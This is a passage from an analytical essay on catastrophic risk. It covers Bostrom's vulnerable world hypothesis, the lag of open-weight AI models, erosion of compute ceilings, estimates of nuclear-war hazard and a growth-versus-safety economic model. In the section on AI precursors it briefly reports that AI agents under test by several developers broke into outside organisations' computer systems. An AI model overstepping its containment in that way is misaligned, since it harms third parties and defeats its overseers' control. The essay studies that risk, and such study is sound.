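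The paper bases its best argument for permanence on the continuing stream of inventions. It suggests that a discovery could be misused within hours or days, while a system able to prevent the misuse would take many years to build, so the system would have to exist beforehand. Suppose that vulnerabilities open at random, once every fifty years on average, and that each closes after twenty. At any given moment there would be a 33% chance that at least one was open. The world would need strict enforcement only a third of the time, but it could not know in advance which third. On these assumptions, the institution has to remain for as long as people keep inventing dangerous things, even though every vulnerability is temporary.

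Bostrom suggests a compromise that fits this case, building the surveillance system in advance but using it far below its full extent. The institution would be permanent, with its harshest powers in force only temporarily. He concedes that even an idle system makes oppression more likely, because whoever gains control of it can switch it on.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to comparing invention to drawing balls blindly from an urn. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that each technology grows out of others in a way that experts can map, much as a good mechanic understands an engine with thousands of parts by knowing which groups of parts do what. He proposes that researchers chart the tree of possible technologies, locate the dangerous ones, the black balls, and leave them undeveloped. That would deal with the danger at its source and reduce the need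 for police to contain it afterwards.

He also objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed group, because he argues that totalitarian governments and ideologies drive people into it. His example is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who is brutalised during China's Cultural Revolution and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If he is right, q can fall as societies become freer, but it can also rise if governments respond to the danger with mass surveillance, which could offset some of the benefit of enforcement.

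Bostrom's paper already contains a partial reply. He amends the urn so that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and strings that tie some of them together, and he recommends slowing research that looks dangerous. But foreseeing a danger does not stop other people from pursuing it, and one cautious inventor achieves little if "an onrush of incautious actors" follows. Bostrom also warns that assessing a risk can increase it by producing information that helps someone do harm, and a published map of black balls would be an extreme example. A map would help an institution choose what to watch, and might let it watch much less, but the institution would still have to stop people from developing the technologies marked as dangerous. Ćirković presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's.

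The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), an Overcoming Bias post about an early version of the paper, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do and noted that heavier weapons need large support teams. This does not refute the hypothesis, which concerns technologies not yet invented, but it weakens any claim that the number of people able to devastate civilisation is already rising. AI is a better-documented case, because researchers have measured how quickly its capabilities spread.

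### Whether the danger from AI returns with each developer

Suppose that the first AI system able to outmanoeuvre people carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the danger lies in the method of building such systems, and later developers all copy a method that has turned out to be safe, humanity runs the 10% risk once, however many systems are built. If ten developers each make their own mistakes, with a 10% risk each, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. The formula for many actors assumes independent failures, so it does not apply to developers who share a method.

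Competition and misuse are both reasons to expect separate failures. Bostrom describes a race in which the leading developer must either launch its system before it is safe or lose its lead to a competitor willing to take greater risks. A developer that is behind has little reason to copy expensive precautions. Safe construction also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, and each new owner of a powerful system adds a separate chance of it.

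Those who expect humanity to face the danger only once can answer that the first safe system would protect everyone from later ones. It might help people invent defences that remove the vulnerability, so nobody would have to guard it. Alternatively, its owners might use it to prevent anyone else from building a rival. Bostrom observes that if one actor can impose its will on the rest of the world, a form of global governance is presumably already in place. In this second case, humanity would avoid facing the danger again only because an institution run by the first system's owners prevented it, and that institution would have to stay in power for as long as others could build a rival.

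If the protection is to come from defences, people need time to build them before the dangerous capability spreads, and at present they would not have long. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, they found in May 2026 that the open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the average lag at three months, or about 7 points. The lag varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

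Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to the kinds of question the tests contain. Even if the true lag were twice as long, only eight months would separate the first system with a dangerous capability from a version that anyone with enough hardware could run, modify and strip of its safeguards. On the day of release, the number of actors rises from a handful to an unknown and much larger number. Nobody can recall a file once people have downloaded it, so an authority that wants to keep the number small has to act before release.

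The lag is partly a choice, though, because companies publish these models voluntarily and governments could forbid it. A ban would remove the quickest way for a capability to spread, but a rival could still train a comparable system unless an authority limited training.

### A fixed ceiling on training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. It is an attractive target for regulation because the largest training runs need many specialised chips, which are easier for inspectors to track than ideas. A fixed limit on compute becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less.

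The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about sixfold every year. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They used three families of Llama models, each trained at several sizes with the same recipe, to estimate how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed any improvement that compute could not explain to better algorithms.

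The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranged from onefold (no improvement) to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama family used. Older evidence from a narrower field suggests a slower rate. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

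Suppose an authority sets a ceiling and efficiency improves threefold a year, a round figure well inside the range Ho and colleagues give. After one year, a capability that used to need three times the ceiling fits under it, even though nobody has broken the rule and the authority has not relaxed it. After two years, so does one that used to need nine times the ceiling, and after five years, one that used to need 243 times (3⁵).

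| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Time until work needing 243 times the ceiling fits | Multiple of the ceiling that fits after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 10 years | 15 |
| 3-fold | Assumption | 5 years | 243 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.1 years | 7,776 |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, most efficient models only | 2.5 years | 59,049 |

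A ceiling of 10²⁵ training operations, adopted before GPT-4, would have ruled out GPT-4 but permitted the much stronger Kimi K2.5. According to data from Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and it scores 126 on the capabilities index. The Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a quarter as many, and it scores 148.

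But this comparison probably exaggerates how fast a real ceiling would erode. Moonshot built its model while other companies were training much larger ones, and a developer can improve a small model by training it on a large model's answers. Under a ceiling that held everywhere, there would be no new large models to learn from, though existing ones would still be available.

Ho and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the leading models now. If so, freezing compute would remove a little under half of the yearly progress. Their range for the first figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the freeze might remove anywhere from about 10% to 80% of the progress.

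The authority could keep lowering the compute ceiling as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁰ within ten years. A single AI chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that total in two days, so inspectors would have to watch anyone who owned a chip instead of just large data centres. Efficiency cannot improve without limit, because training a capable system always takes some compute, but nobody knows where the improvement stops.

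The other remedy is to limit the research. Bostrom would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes it easier to build a bomb. Better training algorithms would similarly weaken a compute ceiling. The proposed treaty to halt superintelligence would restrict research as well as compute.

Such limits could slow the erosion a good deal. The ceiling itself might cause some of this slowing, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Ho and colleagues also say that efficiency may improve faster at large scales than at small ones, though they had too little data to check. If so, limiting the world to small training runs would slow improvements further. If the yearly gain fell from threefold to 1.3-fold, work needing 243 times the ceiling would take 21 years to fit under it instead of five.

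Research is harder to police than chips, however, because an algorithm may fit in a few pages or in the memory of an employee who changes jobs. Bostrom considers censorship of dangerous knowledge a stopgap at best, since other people can rediscover what one group conceals. Even at 1.3-fold a year, the ceiling eventually fails. The limits on research would have gained sixteen years, which might be enough to build defences that make the ceiling unnecessary. If not, the authority would have to restrict research further or start lowering the ceiling.

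## How large the hazard is and whether it stays constant

No AI catastrophe or nuclear war between nuclear-armed rivals has happened, so analysts cannot estimate a yearly hazard by counting past cases. They rely instead on the years without one, near misses, and the judgement of people who study the danger. Their best guesses for nuclear war range from about one in 2,000 to one in 50 a year. According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, such assessments rest largely on intuition and run from zero to certainty.

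### What the quiet years rule out

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the annual hazard had been a constant p, the chance of 81 years without use would be (1 − p)⁸¹, which is 5% when p is about 3.6%. At any higher constant rate, the chance would be below 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of years without use is a quick way to get nearly the same upper limit.

The upper bound on the hazard depends on the year from which the count starts. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimated the chance that the United States or Russia would launch its missiles after mistaking a false alarm for an attack. They counted from 1975, when they assume the present warning systems came into use, and the 37 years without such a launch gave them an upper bound of 8% a year.

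The top of their range was 7% a year. Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, calls that implausible as a constant rate, since it would have made a war 99% likely between the first Soviet test in 1949 and 2019. If the clock starts in 1975 instead, the chance of reaching 2026 without a war is about 2.5%, so a constant 7% is less implausible but still hard to believe.

The record is much less useful for distinguishing among the lower rates. The chance of 81 quiet years is 44% at a hazard of 1% a year, 92% at 0.1% and 99% at 0.01%, so they would not be surprising at any of these rates. But only the lowest rate would make another thousand quiet years likely.

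Another approach is to count the bombing of Japan as one nuclear war in 74 years, which gives a rate of about 1.4% a year. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) makes this calculation but warns against relying on it. In 1945 the United States was the only nuclear power and had no retaliation to fear.

### Only survivors can examine the record

A clean record is also subject to survivorship bias. Suppose a thousand worlds each face a 1% annual hazard of a catastrophe that kills everyone. After 81 years, about 443 worlds are left, and historians in all of them find no past catastrophe. In another thousand worlds with an annual hazard of 0.01%, about 992 are left, and their historians find the same thing. A historian who looks only at her own world's record can't tell which group she is in.

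She might argue that she is probably in the safer group because it has more survivors. If that reasoning is legitimate, the ordinary calculation applies again and the bias disappears. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way.

For nuclear war, the disagreement matters little. One bomb on one city would spoil the record and leave billions of people to notice. Suppose that one nuclear war in ten would leave nobody. Among the histories that still have historians, the share with a clean record at a 1% hazard rises only from 44% to 47%. If nine catastrophes in ten left nobody, it would be 89%, and a clean record would be almost worthless as evidence of safety. People who fear extinction from AI should therefore take little comfort from not having gone extinct. (For natural extinction, the correction turned out to be modest.)

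### Counting near misses

Engineers estimate the failure rate of a reactor that has never failed by working out how often a valve sticks, how often the backup also fails, and how often the operators miss both. Analysts of nuclear war have used the same method, starting with false alarms instead of sticking valves.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled what happens between a warning and a launch. Missile flight times had become so short that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted a policy of launching on warning, before the incoming missiles landed. Using American data on false alarms, they concluded that under such a policy, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

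That 50% is the chance of an alarm in a single crisis, not the yearly chance of war. If such a crisis comes once in fifty years on average, the alarm comes once a century, a yearly chance of 1%. The yearly hazard of war is that 1% multiplied by the chance that leaders act on the alarm. If they would act one time in ten, the hazard is 0.1%.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill in the missing links. Their model follows the American warning system:

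- A sensor reading that might indicate an attack leads to a Missile Display Conference. There were between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
- If a second kind of sensor agrees, officers call a Threat Assessment Conference. There were none in four of those years and two in each of the other three.
- If the officers have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch. The United States is not known to have had one. Russia had an equivalent in 1995, when a Norwegian scientific rocket set off the alarm and its leaders decided not to respond.

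The hazard along one route is the yearly number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that an alarm passes each later stage. The total hazard is the sum over all routes. For example, one alarm a year with a 3% chance of reaching the president, and a 30% chance of causing a launch once it does, would give a hazard of 0.9% a year.

The failure rates of the later stages are hard to estimate because those stages have almost no history. For a safeguard that has never failed in n trials, Barrett and colleagues start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the n successes, which gives an average failure rate of 1/(n + 2). If the Norwegian rocket were the only trial, this rule would put the chance of a launch at one in three, which reflects the starting assumption more than anything Russia's leaders did. Under the same rule, halving the number of false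 alarms lowers the estimated risk by less than half, because fewer alarms mean fewer demonstrations that the system catches them.

Because the inputs were uncertain, Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of plausible values. The median hazard was 0.9% a year and the mean 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the bottom of the range to 0.001%. They admit that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also left out many ways the system might fail. Their false-alarm data were thirty years old, because the American warning command stopped publishing the figures in the mid-1980s.

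Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) estimates that the risk of nuclear war over the whole Cold War, including deliberate escalation and conventional wars that turn nuclear, was 61%, or about 2.1% a year. For the Cuban missile crisis, Lundgren started with President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war was between one in three and one in two, and the 1% estimate of his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. He averaged the midpoint of Kennedy's range with Bundy's figure to get 21.3%, then lowered the result because no war followed. A geometric average, which treats a tenfold difference the same way at any scale, would have given a starting value of about 6.5%.

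The rest of Lundgren's estimate depends heavily on one incident. On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer in a warning bunker, saw an apparent attack by five American missiles and reported it as a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence that it was. Lundgren counts this as the only mishap in which the system mistook an error for an attack, and he credits Petrov's report with keeping the mistake from his superiors. On another reading, Petrov was simply doing his job. Without this incident, Lundgren's estimate of the chance of war by mishap drops from 34.9% to 14.6%.

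Graves uses even fewer events, just the Cuban crisis and Petrov's alarm. He adds the 21 years between them to the 36 years that followed without another, infers one such incident every 57 years, and gives each about a 44% chance of leading to nuclear war. He reports an 11% chance of war within forty years, but these inputs imply about 27%.

In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) set out 14 scenarios in which a nuclear war could start and collected 60 related historical incidents, but declined to give a total probability. Turning incidents into a probability requires judging how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that. Some scholars think that many incidents since 1945 came very close, and at least one thinks that none did. Accounts of a single incident can also differ. In one account of the Cuban crisis, the commander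 of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges ordered his nuclear torpedo readied, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov helped to calm the commander down and the submarine was never close to firing.

Near misses can show which safeguards have been tested and how often, but not how often the last safeguard would fail, because it has never failed.

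### Asking experts and forecasters

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. They asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among the American public. The middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Spread evenly over the period, the expert and superforecaster medians come to about 0.25% and 0.05% a year. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract for a Harvard seminar in October 2025, reports the same expert and superforecaster medians, so it adds no new estimate.

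*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) points out that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions settled soon enough, and often enough, to test their probabilities, which is not possible for nuclear war. It also shows how widely informed people's estimates can differ. The study brought together 36 nuclear experts, country specialists and forecasters in 2024 and gave them hypothetical crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. They estimated the chance of escalation from each level of violence to the next, ending with a nuclear strike on an American state.

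For one crisis with China, participants' answers implied chances of all-out nuclear war that differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the expected wait for such a war would be eleven seconds by one participant's numbers and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of the disagreement between estimates comes from multiplying guesses. A 10% chance at each of five steps gives one in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each gives one in ten billion, so people who differ tenfold on each step end up 100,000-fold apart. Every estimate built from a chain of near misses has the same weakness. Whether a participant was a nuclear specialist or a forecaster made no difference to how high their estimates were.

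Rethink Priorities combined the historical rate, the near-miss model and several surveys to estimate a risk of about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia, calling these figures "deceptively precise". Its sources disagree widely. Experts surveyed in 2005 gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, or about 2.2% a year. No attack occurred in that time, but this is weak evidence against their estimate, which implied an 80% chance of that outcome. Superforecasters' 2018 estimates work out to about 0.4% a year for any nuclear attack by a state.

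In a 2026 interview, the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and called the number crude. Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year* gives his expected time to a war as roughly 35 years. At 2% a year, the chance of war passes one half after about 35 years, but the average wait is 50 years.

| Estimate | Event | Hazard per year | Chance within 100 years if constant |
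|---|---|---|---|
| Lundgren | Nuclear war, at Cold War rates | 2.1% | 88% |
| Particle.news, quoting Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 87% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% | 67% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US–Russian war by false alarm | 0.9% | 60% |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% | 32% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Over 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 22% |
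| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Over 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 5% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the rows cover different events. For example, a nuclear war can kill fewer than 10 million people. But some of the estimates also conflict, because the one for a US–Russian war caused by a false alarm is more than twice the one for a US–Russian war from any cause.

### The hazard has not been constant

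The danger comes in bursts, so none of these numbers describes a typical year. Barrett and colleagues assumed that the chance of a US–Russian crisis was most likely 2% a year and at most 6%, and that each crisis would last 13 to 30 days. That averages about half a day of crisis a year. In their main model, roughly half of the year's risk comes from that half-day, so a day of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as a calm day.

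The war in Ukraine shows how much the risk can depend on events. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted by Carnegie Endowment researchers, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that Russia was 50% likely to use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled its troops in Kherson. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which its forecasters considered similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

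The compounding argument still holds when the risk comes in bursts, because a calm decade followed by two terrifying weeks can add as much to the cumulative hazard as ten average years. There is mixed evidence on whether the average hazard from nuclear weapons is falling. The end of the Cold War presumably lowered it, but Graves thinks it is probably wrong to assume a constant or declining hazard, because the number of nuclear states rose from five in 1970 to nine. The number of pairs that could fight each other rose from 10 to 36, although many of those pairs are friendly.

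Forecasters seem to expect the hazard to decline only slowly. In a 2022 tournament that Williams and colleagues summarise, twelve experts gave a median chance of 1% that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, 3.4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Those answers imply a hazard of about 0.12% a year between 2030 and 2050 and 0.10% a year afterwards. The superforecasters' answers imply a drop of about a third, from 0.07% to 0.045%. Medians of separate questions need not be consistent with each other, so these figures are rough, but the decline they imply is much slower than the steady cut of 5% a year described earlier.

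The decades without nuclear use can't settle whether the hazard is constant. If it had started at 1% a year in 1945 and fallen by 5% every year, the chance of no nuclear use by now would be 82%. If it had stayed at 1%, the chance would be 44%. The record favours the falling hazard by less than two to one, so someone with a modest prior reason to think the hazard is constant can reasonably continue to hold that view.

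### How uncertainty imitates decline

Even if the hazard never changes, people's estimate of it should fall with each year that passes without a catastrophe. Suppose someone starts out thinking the hazard is equally likely to be a constant 1% or a constant 0.01% a year. A year without a catastrophe is slightly more likely at the lower rate, so each one shifts her belief towards it.

| Quiet years | Belief in the 0.01% world | Average hazard, weighted by belief |
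|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.51% |
| 81 | 69% | 0.32% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.13% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.017% |

The hazard was the same in year 500 as in year 0, whichever world she lives in. Only her estimate of it fell, by a factor of thirty, so a graph of the estimate would look as if the risk itself had been reduced. After 81 years she still thinks it 31% likely that she lives in the dangerous world, and if she does, the chance of catastrophe in the next year is 1%, as it was at the start.

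The slow fade described earlier, with a hazard of 1/(100 + t) in year t, can arise in the same way. Suppose she thinks the hazard is constant but could have any size, with small values more likely than large ones and an average of 1%. She gives each hazard h a weight proportional to e^(−100h). After t quiet years, each weight has been multiplied by e^(−ht), so the weights are proportional to e^(−(100 + t)h). This distribution has the same shape and an average of 1/(100 + t). Her estimate follows the slow fade exactly, even though she assumes the true hazard is constant.

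For a permanent institution, it matters a great deal whether we have lowered a risk or only learned that it was low. Suppose someone founds an institution in year 0 and it does nothing useful. After five hundred years without a catastrophe, its defenders could credit it with a thirtyfold fall in the estimated hazard, while its critics could say the danger was never large. The absence of catastrophes alone would not show who was right, but evidence about causes might, for instance if false alarms had become rarer or leaders had gained more time to decide.

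A record without catastrophes also becomes less reassuring when conditions change. Five hundred years without nuclear war in a world with nine nuclear states would be weaker evidence about the risk in a world with thirty. A real reduction in risk can also end, but people can at least check whether its cause is still there.

When a year without nuclear use strengthens the taboo Schelling described, it lowers the hazard and also gives evidence about how large the hazard is. The two effects are easy to confuse because both make people more confident after a long peace, but only the lower hazard makes the next year safer.

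### AI: a chance by some date

Forecasts of AI catastrophe generally give the probability of one by some date, as Ord's one-in-six estimate does for existential risks of all kinds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Spread evenly over the remaining 74 years, that is about 0.14% a year. This calculation assumes that the danger recurs every year at the same rate.

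If the danger lies in a single step, nearly all of the 10% might fall in a few years, with almost nothing afterwards. Humanity would then have about a 90% chance of surviving AI for good. If the hazard is 0.14% every year for ever, the chance of surviving for good is zero. If it grows as more people get hold of dangerous systems, most of the risk before 2100 comes late, and the twenty-second century is more dangerous than the twenty-first. A forecaster with any of these three views would answer 10% on the survey, so nobody can use that number to argue for or against a permanent authority without knowing what the forecaster expects after 2100.

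Years without a catastrophe are even weaker evidence of a low hazard for AI than for nuclear weapons. If systems able to cause a catastrophe had existed for three years without causing one, the same 5% test would rule out only hazards above 63% a year. If no such system exists yet, the test can't rule out any hazard rate.

The remaining evidence comes from precursors. In several cases in 2026, AI agents that different developers were testing entered the computer systems of outside organisations. These cases resemble the false alarms in the warning system, because something that was supposed to stay contained did not, and the consequences stopped well short of catastrophe. They show that one early step in a possible path to catastrophe does happen. Because more than one developer had such a case, the fault is unlikely to lie in one company's methods alone, which is some evidence against the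 hope that a single safe method will end the danger.

A count of such cases could also be turned into a rate if developers reported how many tests they ran. Without that figure, a rise from five cases to ten might mean that agents had become harder to contain, or that developers had run twice as many tests or become more willing to report failures. Each case may lead developers to fix the weakness behind it, and the old rate would then overstate the new one.

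The count is much weaker evidence about the chance of catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues could at least name the stages between a sensor reading and a launch, but there is no agreed list of the stages between an agent entering an outside system and a disaster on the scale of a nuclear war. Many such incidents may not lie on any path to one. Ten incidents without a catastrophe can't rule out a one in four chance that the next will cause one, since ten in a row without one would still happen about 6% of the time. They also can't rule out a chance of one in a billion. At ten incidents a year, the first figure implies about a 94% chance of a catastrophe within the year, and the second implies a chance of one in a hundred million.

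## Whether growth, policy and technology can bring the risk down

The most carefully worked-out reason to expect the danger to fade comes from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of this idea, the hazard rises as technology advances, then falls as people pay to control it. They call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the hypothesis that countries pollute more as they industrialise and less once they can afford to clean up.

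### How the planner chooses

In the model, A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they made no sacrifices for safety. It grows by a fixed percentage every year. An imaginary planner decides what fraction of A people actually consume. That fraction is x, so x = 1 means no sacrifice and x = 0.5 means that people give up half of what they could have. The sacrifice might be money spent on detecting pandemics, or the income people lose when the planner bans a profitable but dangerous process. The hazard rate is

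d × A^α × x^β

where d is a constant, α sets how fast the hazard grows with technology, and β sets how fast it falls as people give up consumption. In the published simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the hazard, and halving the fraction consumed cuts it to a quarter.

If β is larger than α, people can lower the hazard by keeping their living standards where they are and spending all the gains from growth on safety. For example, suppose α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, so it falls by half. If β is no larger than α, people can avoid catastrophe only by driving their consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as destroying civilisation by other means.

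The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. In the simulation she discounts it by 2% a year, so a benefit a century away counts for about 14% of the same benefit today. She gives up consumption only while the added safety is worth more than the consumption lost. When people are poor, no sacrifice is worth making, so x stays at 1 and the hazard grows with technology. Once they are rich enough, x begins to fall, fast enough to reduce the hazard.

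### Why the value of consumption has to fall quickly

Whether humanity can survive indefinitely on this path depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At γ = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, so a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to everyone. At γ = 1.5, a 1% rise is worth half as much to someone four times as rich.

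The planner weighs the value of 1% more consumption against the expected loss from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while the value of 1% more consumption keeps shrinking. The two stay equal only if the hazard shrinks too. The hazard eventually falls by a constant percentage a year, like the steady cut described earlier, so the cumulative hazard is finite.

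If γ is exactly 1, the value of 1% more consumption stays constant while the value of the future grows linearly. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, as in the slow fade, and catastrophe is certain. If γ is below 1, the value of the future grows as fast as the value of that extra consumption, and the hazard settles at a floor above zero.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a central estimate of γ from macroeconomics, 1.5, and cite several studies that support a value above 1. But economists infer γ from how people save, invest and work at present levels of wealth, and nobody knows whether the same value would hold for the people in the model, who are many times richer.

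### The simulated curve

The simulation starts in 1949, when a war between nuclear-armed superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is the present. The hazard today is about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. It peaks at a little under 0.2% near year 100. The chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe from year 75 onwards is about 65%.

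The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assumed today's hazard rate and, for clarity, chose β partly so that the hazard would peak at about year 100. Elsewhere in the paper, they calculate what β would be if Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are right that $400 billion, well spent over a decade, would cut existential risk for that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. Cutting the risk by about 5% with about 0.06% of world consumption implies a β of at least 87, which would make the first spending on safety far more effective than in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this figure only to argue that safety spending has diminishing returns.

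With the published parameters, the hazard falls slowly after its peak. The long-run decline is 0.4% a year, which halves the hazard about every 170 years. It returns to today's level around year 200 and doesn't fall to 1% a century until nearly 700 years from now. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

Faster growth still helps in this model, because the risk people run at any level of technology is the hazard there multiplied by the time they spend there. A sudden ten-year leap forward today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, even though it would bring the peak in hazard closer. Faster growth helps however high the peak is, because in the model people have to cross it sooner or later and going slowly only prolongs the crossing. A commenter in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that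 the argument fails if the peak is high enough. That objection works if people can use the extra time from slower growth to lower the peak, or can stop for good at a safe level of technology.

### Stopping for good

Whether there is a safe level of technology at which to stop depends on the kind of risk. If the danger comes from having a technology, permanent stagnation makes eventual catastrophe certain, because the hazard rate stays constant and above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again, and enough repetitions would eventually end in catastrophe.

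Growth doesn't have to stay at 2% for survival to be possible. With the simulation's parameters, technology only has to grow faster than t⁵, where t is time in years. If it grew exactly as t⁵, its growth rate would fall to 0.5% by year 1,000. If growth slows more than that, catastrophe becomes certain even though technology never stops improving.

For roughly the next 270 years, a freeze that held the hazard at today's 0.1% a year would give a better chance of survival than following the simulated curve, which first climbs above today's level and then takes a long time to make up the difference. After 270 years, both paths have about a 75% chance of survival. From then on the freeze does worse, because its chance of survival keeps falling toward zero while the simulated path's levels off at 65%. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that concern for the short term is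 what can justify slowing technology.

The conclusion reverses for transition risk, which comes from taking new technological steps. If the hazard depends on how fast technology is changing, it drops to zero when the change stops, so stopping completely is safest. Slowing down without stopping may not help, because the total risk can be the same at any speed. But if running two experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other, slower is safer, at least without a policy response.

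A policy response can favour faster development, since one safety measure may cover several experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new germs, for example, protects against releases from every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model overemphasises the savings from sharing and that it is not a thorough study of transition risk.

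Jones's "Russian roulette" model is the special case in which every doubling of technology carries the same risk, however long it takes. If γ is above 1, the planner allows a limited number of doublings and then stops technological growth for ever. Suppose each doubling carries a 6.7% chance of catastrophe, γ is 1.5, and people today could consume nine times the level at which life is barely worth living, as in the simulation. The planner then allows two more doublings, at a combined risk of about 13%. If each doubling carried only a 0.7% chance, the planner would allow about eight, at a combined risk of 5.5%.

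Trammell and Aschenbrenner found that the planner's decision to stop experimenting completely is a fragile result. If running experiments together is even slightly more dangerous than spacing them out, she never stops completely, because she can make the risk of each step as small as she likes by going slowly enough. Jones also has a richer model in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that growth is not harmful in that model, but it competes with safety for researchers. According to the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, Jones finds in later work on AI that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, although longer lives might.

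Jones's planner simply decides to halt experiments, but in a world of many governments and companies, a permanent halt needs an institution that can prevent further experiments for as long as anyone wants to run them.

The world faces both kinds of risk at once. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, goes further and dismisses technological pauses in general because a pause "merely increases exposure time".

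That is true of a permanent freeze, but a short pause adds little risk. Five extra years at 0.1% a year would lower the 65% chance of survival by about 0.3 percentage points. If developers used those years to cut a one-off danger from AI from 10% to 9%, the chance of getting past it would rise from 90% to 91%. That would raise the overall chance of survival by about twice as much as the pause lowered it.

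### What a lapse would cost

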